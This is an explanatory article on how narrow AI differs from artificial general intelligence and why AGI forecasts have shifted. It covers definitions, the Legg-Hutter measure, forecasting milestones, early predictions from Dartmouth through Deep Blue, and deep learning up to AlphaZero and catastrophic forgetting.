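# From narrow AI to artificial general intelligence: what separates them, and why forecasts of the date have moved

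## What separates narrow AI from general AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as playing chess, recognising a face or translating a letter. For most of its history the field has produced narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task and whose skill does not carry over to others. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. Researchers have pursued AGI since the 1950s. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineers' professional body IEEE, points out that they still have no agreed test for whether a system has reached it.

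The lack of a test for AGI causes the most trouble in forecasting. "AGI by 2035" might mean that computers will do most office work by then, or that no surgeon or plumber will be able to compete with a machine. Those two events could be decades apart, so a forecast date is of little use unless the forecaster also defines AGI.

### A chess program, an image classifier and a person

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. An image classifier, a program that learns from labelled photographs, can only assign new photographs labels from a fixed list, such as "spaniel" or "fire engine". Kasparov can play chess, recognize a spaniel and do many other kinds of task, such as cooking, reading a contract and comforting a friend.

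A narrow system can outperform a more general one at its own task. Deep Blue beat the best chess player alive in a match, and a good classifier may label its own categories more accurately than most people would. People have general intelligence even though most of them are mediocre at most things, so a general system need not be brilliant at any one task.

Narrow and general intelligence differ most in how they handle something new. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) observes that if the rules of chess were changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. A new rule that pawns may move backwards, for example, could be explained to Kasparov in one sentence. The classifier has a limitation similar to Deep Blue's. To add okapis to its list, someone has to collect labelled pictures of okapis and train it again,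 and no number of pictures will teach it chess, because it can only produce labels.

IEEE distinguishes general intelligence by the ability to learn new skills efficiently and to transfer knowledge between settings without retraining for each task. Not everyone gives this ability the same weight. A system could handle a wide range of tasks without any learning, for example by routing each task to one of a thousand narrow programs. Critics similarly argue that the breadth of today's large AI models comes from enormous quantities of training text, not from an ability to reason through new kinds of problems. Researchers also disagree about whether a general system must learn from as few examples as a person does, and whether it needs a body.

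People are not fully general either. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that much of human intelligence is suited to situations from our evolutionary past, such as social life, vision and the control of movement. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. For problems outside these areas, we rely on slow, cumbersome aids like mathematics. Generality is a matter of degree. A program that could learn any board game from its rules would be more general than Deep Blue and far less general than a child. Anyone who gives a date for AGI therefore has to decide how general a system must be to count.

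### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, wrote for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper was about arms races, and Gubrud feared that self-replicating factories and fully automated military production would push rival powers towards striking first. He defined advanced AGI as systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks from running a mine to planning a battle.

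Gubrud's phrase did not catch on, and the people who later spread it had not seen his paper. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with the provisional title "Real AI", which he knew would annoy people. He asked friends by email for a better one. Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without great enthusiasm. He learned of Gubrud's paper some years later.

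The futurist Ray Kurzweil had already used "strong AI" and "narrow AI" for much the same contrast. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked "strong AI" because its usual opposite is "weak AI", an odd description of Deep Blue, and because philosophers were already using the term for something else. They kept "narrow AI", which their book applies to programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as chess, medical diagnosis or theorem-proving.

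The philosophers' sense of "strong AI" comes from John Searle, who named the idea in order to attack it. In Goertzel's summary, it is the hypothesis that if a system behaves as if it has a mind, we should assume that it really has one. Searle's Chinese Room argument imagines a person who produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding any of them. AGI concerns abilities, so a machine could fully meet Gubrud's definition without settling whether it has a mind.

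### A formula for general intelligence

Legg later tried to make the idea exact. He and Hutter collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that answers those actions with an observation and a reward. A guessing game will do: the agent guesses how many heads two coins will show, sees the coins land, and wins a dollar if it was right. Legg and Hutter then defined the universal intelligence of an agent as

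$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into probabilities for the next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
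- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum $\Sigma$. Each extra bit of description halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one about one in a million.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the resulting score.

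Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight in their measure of intelligence because they wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue scores poorly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess is one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one generally scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still. In theory, the formula can therefore measure how general a system is.

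Nobody can calculate those numbers. Finding $K$ requires knowing the shortest program that produces a given description. That means trying all the shorter programs, but some of them run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will never stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition and expected practical tests to approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) presents one such test and acknowledges that the original measure cannot evaluate real agents directly.

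Legg and Hutter's measure has deeper problems than computability. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in those at or below 100. The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter called this choice nearly harmless because switching computers changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. But those bits are in an exponent in their formula, so a shift of 100 bits can multiply an environment's weight by $2^{100}$. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that one can pick a reference computer that gives enormous weight to a world in which any departure from a chosen behaviour ends all reward forever. Such choices can bring any computable agent, including Deep Blue, arbitrarily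 close to the top score, and the theoretically perfect agent of the original scheme arbitrarily close to the bottom. Leike and Hutter therefore describe the measure's scores as "entirely subjective".

Later measures are meant to be testable. François Chollet's, for example, concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Forecasters have mostly instead defined their milestones by the work AI can do.

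### The milestones that forecasters use

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defines HLMI as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Every task" includes physical work, and "more cheaply" adds a cost condition that most definitions of AGI lack. A robot that could repair a roof, but only for ten times a roofer's wage, would not count. Other surveys have used "HLMI" for a less demanding standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which machines collectively had to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, a threshold that presumably leaves out the hardest ones.

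*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines labour as fully automated when, for every occupation, unaided machines can do the work better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to ignore jobs in which being human is the point, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably fill every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Respondents nevertheless put it about 70 years later on average, so the wording of a milestone can evidently move forecasts by decades even when the logic hardly changes.

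Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its effects. Writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky (2016) roughly described it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". A highly capable system that never left the laboratory would not qualify, but a narrow system for surveillance or weapons might if it changed society enough. This openness makes the definition vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to, and Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood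 it.

| Milestone | What must be true | Physical work included? | Cheaper than people? | Must the world already have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (most definitions) | Machines match people at nearly all cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | No | No | No |
| HLMI (2017 wording) | Machines beat people at every task | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could take over every occupation | Yes | Yes | No |
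| Transformative AI | AI causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes |

People disagree about what counts as AGI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compares several definitions in its briefing *AGI*. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions use economic measures, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. METR uses the term only for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that take months.

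### How to read a timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a milestone will arrive. People often quote it as a single year, but that year should be based on a probability for every date. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. It is not the date they expect the milestone to arrive, because half of their probability lies later, possibly much later. The 10% date marks an early arrival that the forecaster thinks is unlikely but possible. Someone who has to prepare for the milestone may care more about this date than about the median.

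*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports the results of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of 170 people who worked in AI. Their median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. As is usual in such forecasts, the gap between the 50% and 90% dates is longer than the gap between the 10% and 50% dates, here nearly twice as long, because progress can be slow for a very long time. The forecast is consistent with 2022 passing without HLMI, since it implied a 90% chance of that outcome.

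Survey designers can ask about such a curve by fixing either the year or the probability. They can ask how likely the milestone is within ten years, or how many years must pass before its probability reaches 10%. A perfectly consistent respondent would describe the same curve both ways.

Many timelines are also conditional. A forecaster may assume that no war, regulation or chip shortage will slow the work. The unconditional probability of arrival by a given date is the chance of arrival without a slowdown multiplied by the chance of no slowdown, plus the chance of arrival with a slowdown multiplied by the chance of a slowdown.

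### One forecaster, three dates

Maria, an invented forecaster, has a single view of how AI will progress. If nothing slows the field down, she gives AGI in METR's sense, read as an ability whether or not firms use it, a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2034 and 90% by 2055. She thinks firms and governments will then need eight years to reorganise around the technology before the change rivals the industrial revolution. She expects robots that can do the last manual trades more cheaply than people to arrive 25 years after AGI. Real forecasters would be unsure of these delays too, but fixing them keeps the arithmetic simple.

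| Maria's milestone | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (METR's definition) | 2029 | 2034 | 2055 |
| Transformative AI | 2037 | 2042 | 2063 |
| Full automation of labour | 2054 | 2059 | 2080 |

A newspaper that quoted her medians without saying what each one referred to could present her as an enthusiast, a moderate or a sceptic. If it printed the 2059 figure one year and the 2034 figure the next, readers would conclude that she had moved her forecast 25 years earlier. A different theory could also reverse the order of her rows. If she had thought that an AI system confined to scientific research could remake the economy by itself, she would have put transformative AI before AGI.

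Suppose Maria sees a 25% chance of a slowdown severe enough to rule out AGI before 2055. Her overall chance of AGI by 2034 drops from 50% to 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%. Without a slowdown, she gives AGI a two-thirds chance by 2040, so her overall chance by that year is 0.75 × 2/3, or 50%. Her unconditional median is therefore 2040, six years later than the figure in the table, though she has not changed her mind about the technology.

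## Early predictions of general AI and why they failed, 1956 to 1997

### What the founders expected

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), in which four researchers proposed that ten people work together for two months in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely "that a machine can be made to simulate it". They hoped to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these goals that summer, but gave no date for a machine with the full range of human abilities. They thought the computers of 1955 might be too slow and too small to simulate many higher functions of the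 brain, but that the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of those computers.

Early forecasts came from individuals such as Herbert Simon, one of the first AI researchers, who predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. His best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". It is usually dated to 1965, when it was reprinted in one of his books, but Muehlhauser (2016), who read many early forecasts in context, dates it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon said that people would keep an economic advantage in jobs with rough, irregular surroundings, in some kinds of loosely defined problem-solving and in face-to-face services. He was forecasting what machines would be able to do, without the cost condition later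 included in the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Marvin Minsky, a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. The article's journalist, Brad Darrach, described a robot roaming the halls of a laboratory, but the staff said they had never demonstrated this to him. Darrach also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

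By then, some of the founders were already pushing back their dates. I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date back 16 years. He now expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. It is hard to know how many of his colleagues shared such hopes, because the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast.

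### Looking ahead in checkers

The optimists could cite working programs. One of the most impressive was Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program, which eventually learned to play as well as a good county player and far better than Samuel himself (Michie, 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*).

Samuel's program chose its moves as chess programs did, by looking a few moves ahead, scoring each resulting position, and working backwards on the assumption that both sides would play their best. Suppose White can play A or B. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +5 and −3 to White. After B, the two replies lead to positions worth +1 and +2. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, so A is worth −3, B is worth +1, and White should play B. If the program could look ahead to the end of the game, the scores would be wins, losses and draws. In any serious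 game the end is too far away, so the programmer supplies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good a position is from features such as the number of pieces left.

The number of positions grows too fast as a program looks further ahead. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, means examining about 1.5 million lines of play. Looking eight ahead means examining more than two trillion. AI researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A faster computer helps little, since a machine 35 times as fast can look only one move further in the same time.

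People often avoid the combinatorial explosion by seeing a problem differently. Michie illustrates this with a puzzle devised by John McCarthy, another of the Dartmouth authors. If two opposite corner squares are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes cover the remaining 62 squares, with each domino covering two adjacent squares? A program that tries arrangements one by one will have too many to get through, certainly on a larger board. A person may notice that opposite corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no, for a board of any even size. No program of the time could come up with this approach by itself.

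### Knowledge written in by hand

A program could also avoid a long search if people gave it enough knowledge of its subject. Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and colleagues developed DENDRAL in the 1960s to work out the structure of organic molecules. Its input was a chemical formula and a mass spectrum, which records the masses of the fragments a molecule breaks into. It used stored rules of chemistry to determine which groups of atoms the molecule must contain and which it could not, so it could abandon most candidate structures before finishing them. For di-n-decyl ether, 11,428,365 structures fit the formula. DENDRAL's rules for mass spectra cut these to 22,366, and a count of one kind of atomic group, from another instrument, left only one. By Michie's account, DENDRAL outperformed postdoctoral chemists on certain classes of compound.

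Programs of this kind became known as expert systems. People had to write a separate set of rules for each one. DENDRAL's rules were useless for medicine, so the builders of MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, had to collect several hundred new ones from specialists. This took a lot of work but was feasible for one narrow subject.

Nobody knew how to program common sense. Terry Winograd's program could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table top in English, but only because its blocks world required so little knowledge. Winograd illustrated the difficulty with two sentences, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". Readers see at once that "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second. The two sentences have the same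 grammatical structure, so the reader has to use knowledge of councils, demonstrations and revolutions to tell them apart. The next sentence may require knowledge of something else entirely.

### Dreyfus's objection and Moravec's paradox

In his 1965 report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that researchers were misreading their early results. Their mistake, later called the first-step fallacy, was to assume that a simple program that worked was the first step towards real intelligence. Dreyfus compared this to a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the Moon. The man is closer, but he cannot reach the Moon by getting better at climbing.

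Many technologies started with weak first steps, so the objection has force only if there is a reason why the method must stop working. The programs of the 1960s had two such limits, the combinatorial explosion in search and the need for people to supply the relevant knowledge by hand. Muehlhauser, who read Dreyfus's report half a century later, judges its criticisms largely correct and for roughly the right reasons, though he admits that he cannot be sure he would have accepted them at the time. Dreyfus weakened his case by writing that "digital computers" could not do things when he meant computers programmed in the style of the day. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, expressed a related doubt in 1961, when he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component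 has an easily described job.

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed to a further mistake. Computers had turned out to be fairly good at things that people find hard, such as checkers and intelligence tests, but hopeless at things a one-year-old can do, such as recognising objects and moving around a room. Moravec explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Sight and movement have evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills feel simple only because we perform them without conscious effort.

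Michie had made much the same observation in 1973, when he wrote that "every man is a Grandmaster" at finding his way about and using his hands. He compared the Apollo guidance computer, which took a spacecraft to the Moon and back, with a machine that would go down to the tobacconist and back. The first journey follows a few equations. On the second, the stairs may be blocked, the door may be locked and it may be raining. Anyone who judges a machine's progress by how hard its tasks are for people will therefore think general AI is nearer than it is. Simon partly avoided this mistake, because he expected people to keep their advantage in rough surroundings, among other places.

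### The Lighthill report and the Michie poll

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was worried that AI research was not delivering what researchers had promised. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), it chose an outsider, the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for an unbiased view, although people have disputed how independent he was. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared with replies from people in and around the field in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

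Lighthill divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain and nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two. He called the bridge building robots, by which he meant programs and devices that imitate human abilities without doing useful work. He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than researchers had hoped, and very little in the bridge. He blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion. Programs worked when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about one subject, as with DENDRAL, but general problem-solvers had always disappointed. He reported that people who studied this work generally thought it unrealistic to expect, before the end of the century, highly general systems that could learn from a large body of knowledge. Some respected scientists, however, had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence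 was possible in the 1980s.

The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that Lighthill had misdescribed the bridge, which Sutherland saw as basic research into the mechanisms that can produce intelligent behaviour. He thought both of the other areas depended on it. Lighthill was right that the century would end without a general system, but he wrongly thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach". By the late 1990s banks were using machines to read handwritten cheques.

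The British government ended support for AI research at all but two universities, and the US defence research agency reduced its AI funding around the same time. *What is science for?* (2020), a historical study of the affair, notes that people have considered Lighthill's criticisms a major cause of the slowdown. But funding had already been falling before he wrote. The US government cancelled its funding for machine translation after a critical review in 1966. The slump was also not universal. Muehlhauser cites a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who counts roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

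Researchers had become more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In February 1973 Michie published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Respondents estimated how long it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% of those who answered said 20 years or less, 32% said between 20 and 50, and 42% said more than 50. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, cautions in its summary, *Michie Survey*, that little is known about the method and that Michie may not have run the poll himself.

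In Michie's 1972 poll, the median prediction for general AI was 50 years away. Katja Grace points out in *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) that this contradicts the usual story that researchers have always said "twenty years". The median was also longer than in almost all the surveys that followed up to 2015, which mostly had medians of 30 to 40 years. It may be inflated, because respondents seem to have had only five options, and someone who thought 35 years might have rounded up to 50. By most people's reckoning, 2022 passed without general AI, so even this cautious group was, on the whole, too optimistic.

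### Expert systems and Deep Blue

The next wave of enthusiasm was about narrow AI. By 1986, an expert system called R1, which configured computer orders, was saving the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and by 1988 the AI industry was worth billions of dollars. Hardly anyone took this as a sign that general AI was close. Older researchers remembered the high expectations of the 1960s, and at a 1984 panel one of them, Drew McDermott, warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high again. In the collection he examined, Muehlhauser found only three predictions of human-level AI published by individuals from 1971 to 1992. All three, including two by Moravec, were made by extrapolating computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain.

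Some early AI researchers believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding human thought. Deep Blue's 3½ to 2½ victory over Garry Kasparov in May 1997 tested that belief, thirty years later than Simon had predicted.

Deep Blue looked ahead, scored positions and worked backwards, as Samuel's program had done. The biggest change was speed. Its 480 purpose-built chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in the three minutes a player might spend on a tournament move. Even that is too few to follow every line of play seven moves deep, so Deep Blue, like other chess programs, skipped lines that could not affect its choice. For example, once it had found one strong reply to a bad move, it did not need to examine the other replies. In the best case, this doubles the depth a program can reach.

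Deep Blue's evaluation function scored a position on about 8,000 features, such as how exposed the king was, and its builders set most of the weights by hand with a grandmaster's help. Lighthill had found that the chess programs of 1972 played no better than a county club player, and he concluded that the computer contributed speed and reliability while "the intelligence contribution is human". That division of work still applied to Deep Blue in 1997, although it played far better than the earlier programs.

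Very little of Deep Blue could be used for anything else. Its chips generated chess moves, and it scored positions by features such as the safety of the king, which have no use in medicine or translation. Its general method, looking ahead through possible moves and working backwards to choose one, was about forty years old. That method did not suit Go, which has far more moves to consider and positions that are much harder to score. AlphaGo first beat a world-class Go player in 2016, using other methods. The founders of AI had assumed that mastering chess would lead to general intelligence, but it had not done so.

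### The record of past predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to assess forecasts of general AI as a group, using a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. He and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor, because experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and someone who forecasts general AI may wait decades.

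The predictions often differed by fifty years or more, but many put the arrival of AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala found this in 21 of the 62 predictions they counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 they counted as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Twenty years is convenient because it is soon enough to make the work seem important and late enough that nobody will check during the forecaster's present career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI for the end of their own lives and found little support for it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

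The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority instead of a stated argument, and they agree this was an error. As a result, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, the *Life* journalist, as an expert. Some people, including Good and Moravec, were in both groups.

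Armstrong then counted the predictions again by the forecasters' occupation. Separately, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions, and calculated median dates for each group.

| Who made the prediction | Share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead (Armstrong's recount) | Median date in predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|
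| AGI researchers | 54% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 2101 |

The groups clearly differ, although the dates for futurists and for others rest on only six people each. The reason is less clear. AGI researchers may know more about the problem than their colleagues, or people who think AGI is close may be more likely to study it. We can't determine from the table which group is right, but it does remove the original basis for saying that experts and laymen forecast alike.

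The edited data also give some support to the claim that early forecasters were overoptimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years ahead, which was the median for the whole set. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been about 1.6%. But these were public statements, and people with exciting views are more likely to make them. When AI Impacts compared such statements with surveys of similar people, the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Simon, Minsky and Good may have been more optimistic than their colleagues, whom nobody surveyed until 1972.

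## Superhuman narrow systems and the belief that general AI was decades away, 1997 to 2017

In 2006, AI researchers, including every surviving participant in the 1956 Dartmouth project, met at Dartmouth College. The organisers asked them when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41% were "more than 50 years" and another 41% were "never". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) published these results, and says that by then general AI was only a long-term guiding idea for most of the field, which worked on specific scientific and engineering problems.

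Over the next eleven years, machines overtook people at several of those specific problems, yet most researchers still thought general AI was decades away. Much of the reason was how the winning systems worked.

### Learning one task from examples

DENDRAL and Deep Blue relied on knowledge that people wrote by hand. A machine learning program instead derives its rule from examples. The most successful kind is the neural network, a large formula made of simple units that each combine several numbers and pass on the result. Adjustable numbers called weights determine how much each input counts. In deep learning, the units form many layers.

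The US government report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (National Science and Technology Council, 2016) compares a model's weights to knobs on the front of a box. The builder collects examples, sets some aside for testing, and chooses an objective, such as minimizing labelling errors. Training then adjusts the knobs to better meet that objective.

A network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input, is enough to show how gradient descent works. Suppose the network should turn 2 into 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is 2, so the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error at this point is −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from *w* raises it to 1.8, the output rises to 3.6 and the error falls to 5.76. More steps bring *w* close to 3, where the error is zero. Gradient descent works the same way on millions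 of weights at once.

AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, made the method famous in 2012. It won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify objects in photographs, by a wide margin. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the best error rate in the contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. The council credits large collections of data, better learning methods and faster computers. It also warns that such programs could fail in strange ways. For example, people could construct images that looked like random noise to humans but that the network would confidently label as a particular object.

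### From Atari to AlphaZero

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how DeepMind, a London company, trained networks to play games for the Atari 2600, an old home console. The ImageNet photographs came with correct labels, but the moves in a game have no such labels, and the score may change long after the move that earned the points. The networks therefore learned by trial and error from rewards, a method called reinforcement learning.

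The network received the last four screens as pixels. For each joystick action it produced a number, an estimate of the future reward if the player took that action. The program usually chose the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, so that it would also find out about moves it currently rated poorly. If $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for action $a$ in situation $s$, training moved it towards

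$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward the player has just received, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2 points. The program moves left, wins 1 point, and reaches a screen where the best action has an estimate of 3. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to raise the estimate from 2 towards 3.7. Over millions of these corrections, the estimates also rise for the earlier moves that made a hit possible.

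Mnih and colleagues used the same network design and settings for seven games. Their program outperformed all earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. A 2015 version, called DQN (deep Q-network), outscored professional game testers on 47% of a larger set of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play.

Nobody had written a good formula for scoring positions in Go, so DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to score them. One network, trained at first on the games of strong players, suggested plausible moves, so the program had to follow only a few lines of play. Another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimates that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million practice games, compared with perhaps 50,000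 in Lee's lifetime.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learned without human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and the same design reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The word "general" in the title refers to the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the chess network could not play shogi.

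Even so, AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue. If the rules of chess had changed, DeepMind could have entered the new rules and retrained the program without a grandmaster's help or new chips, though Kasparov would still have needed only an explanation of the rules to start playing.

### Forgetting old games and failing at altered ones

Training one network on chess and then on shogi usually fails to produce a network that plays both well, because it loses its skill at chess as it learns shogi. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Learning shogi changes the weights that chess depends on, and nothing in ordinary training protects them.

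Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues measured the effect at DeepMind in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). They picked ten Atari games at random from those that DQN could play at least as well as a person, and trained a single network on them in turn, sometimes returning to an earlier game. On each game, random play counted as 0 and human-level play or better as 1, so the highest possible total was 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, and the network never learned to play more than one game.

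Their remedy was to protect the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. While the network learns task B, it minimises

$$E_B + \frac{c}{2}\left[F_1 (w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

$E_B$ is the error on task B. The rest is a penalty for moving the weights away from the values they had after task A. For the first weight, $w_1$ is the current value, $a_1$ is the value after task A, and $F_1$ estimates how much the weight matters to task A. $c$ determines how strongly task A counts.

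A hypothetical network has two weights. Task A requires the first weight to be 3 and does not use the second, so training leaves them at 3 and 0. Task B requires the weights to add up to 1. Training on B with ordinary gradient descent lowers both equally, to 2 and −1, so the network can do B but can no longer do A. With a heavy penalty on changing the first weight alone, the network ends up at 3 and −2 and can do both.

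With this penalty, Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network learned several Atari games, although it also had a component for recognising which game it was playing and a few weights reserved for each game. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated part of the work on images of handwritten digits. They confirmed that the penalty greatly reduces forgetting but found that it makes new tasks slightly harder to learn. They still call forgetting the main obstacle to learning tasks one after another.

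A network does not forget one task while learning another if its training mixes examples from all the tasks, and by 2015 researchers had trained single networks this way to play several Atari games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the system would have to store and replay examples of every one. They called the lack of a method for continual learning "a key barrier" to artificial general intelligence.

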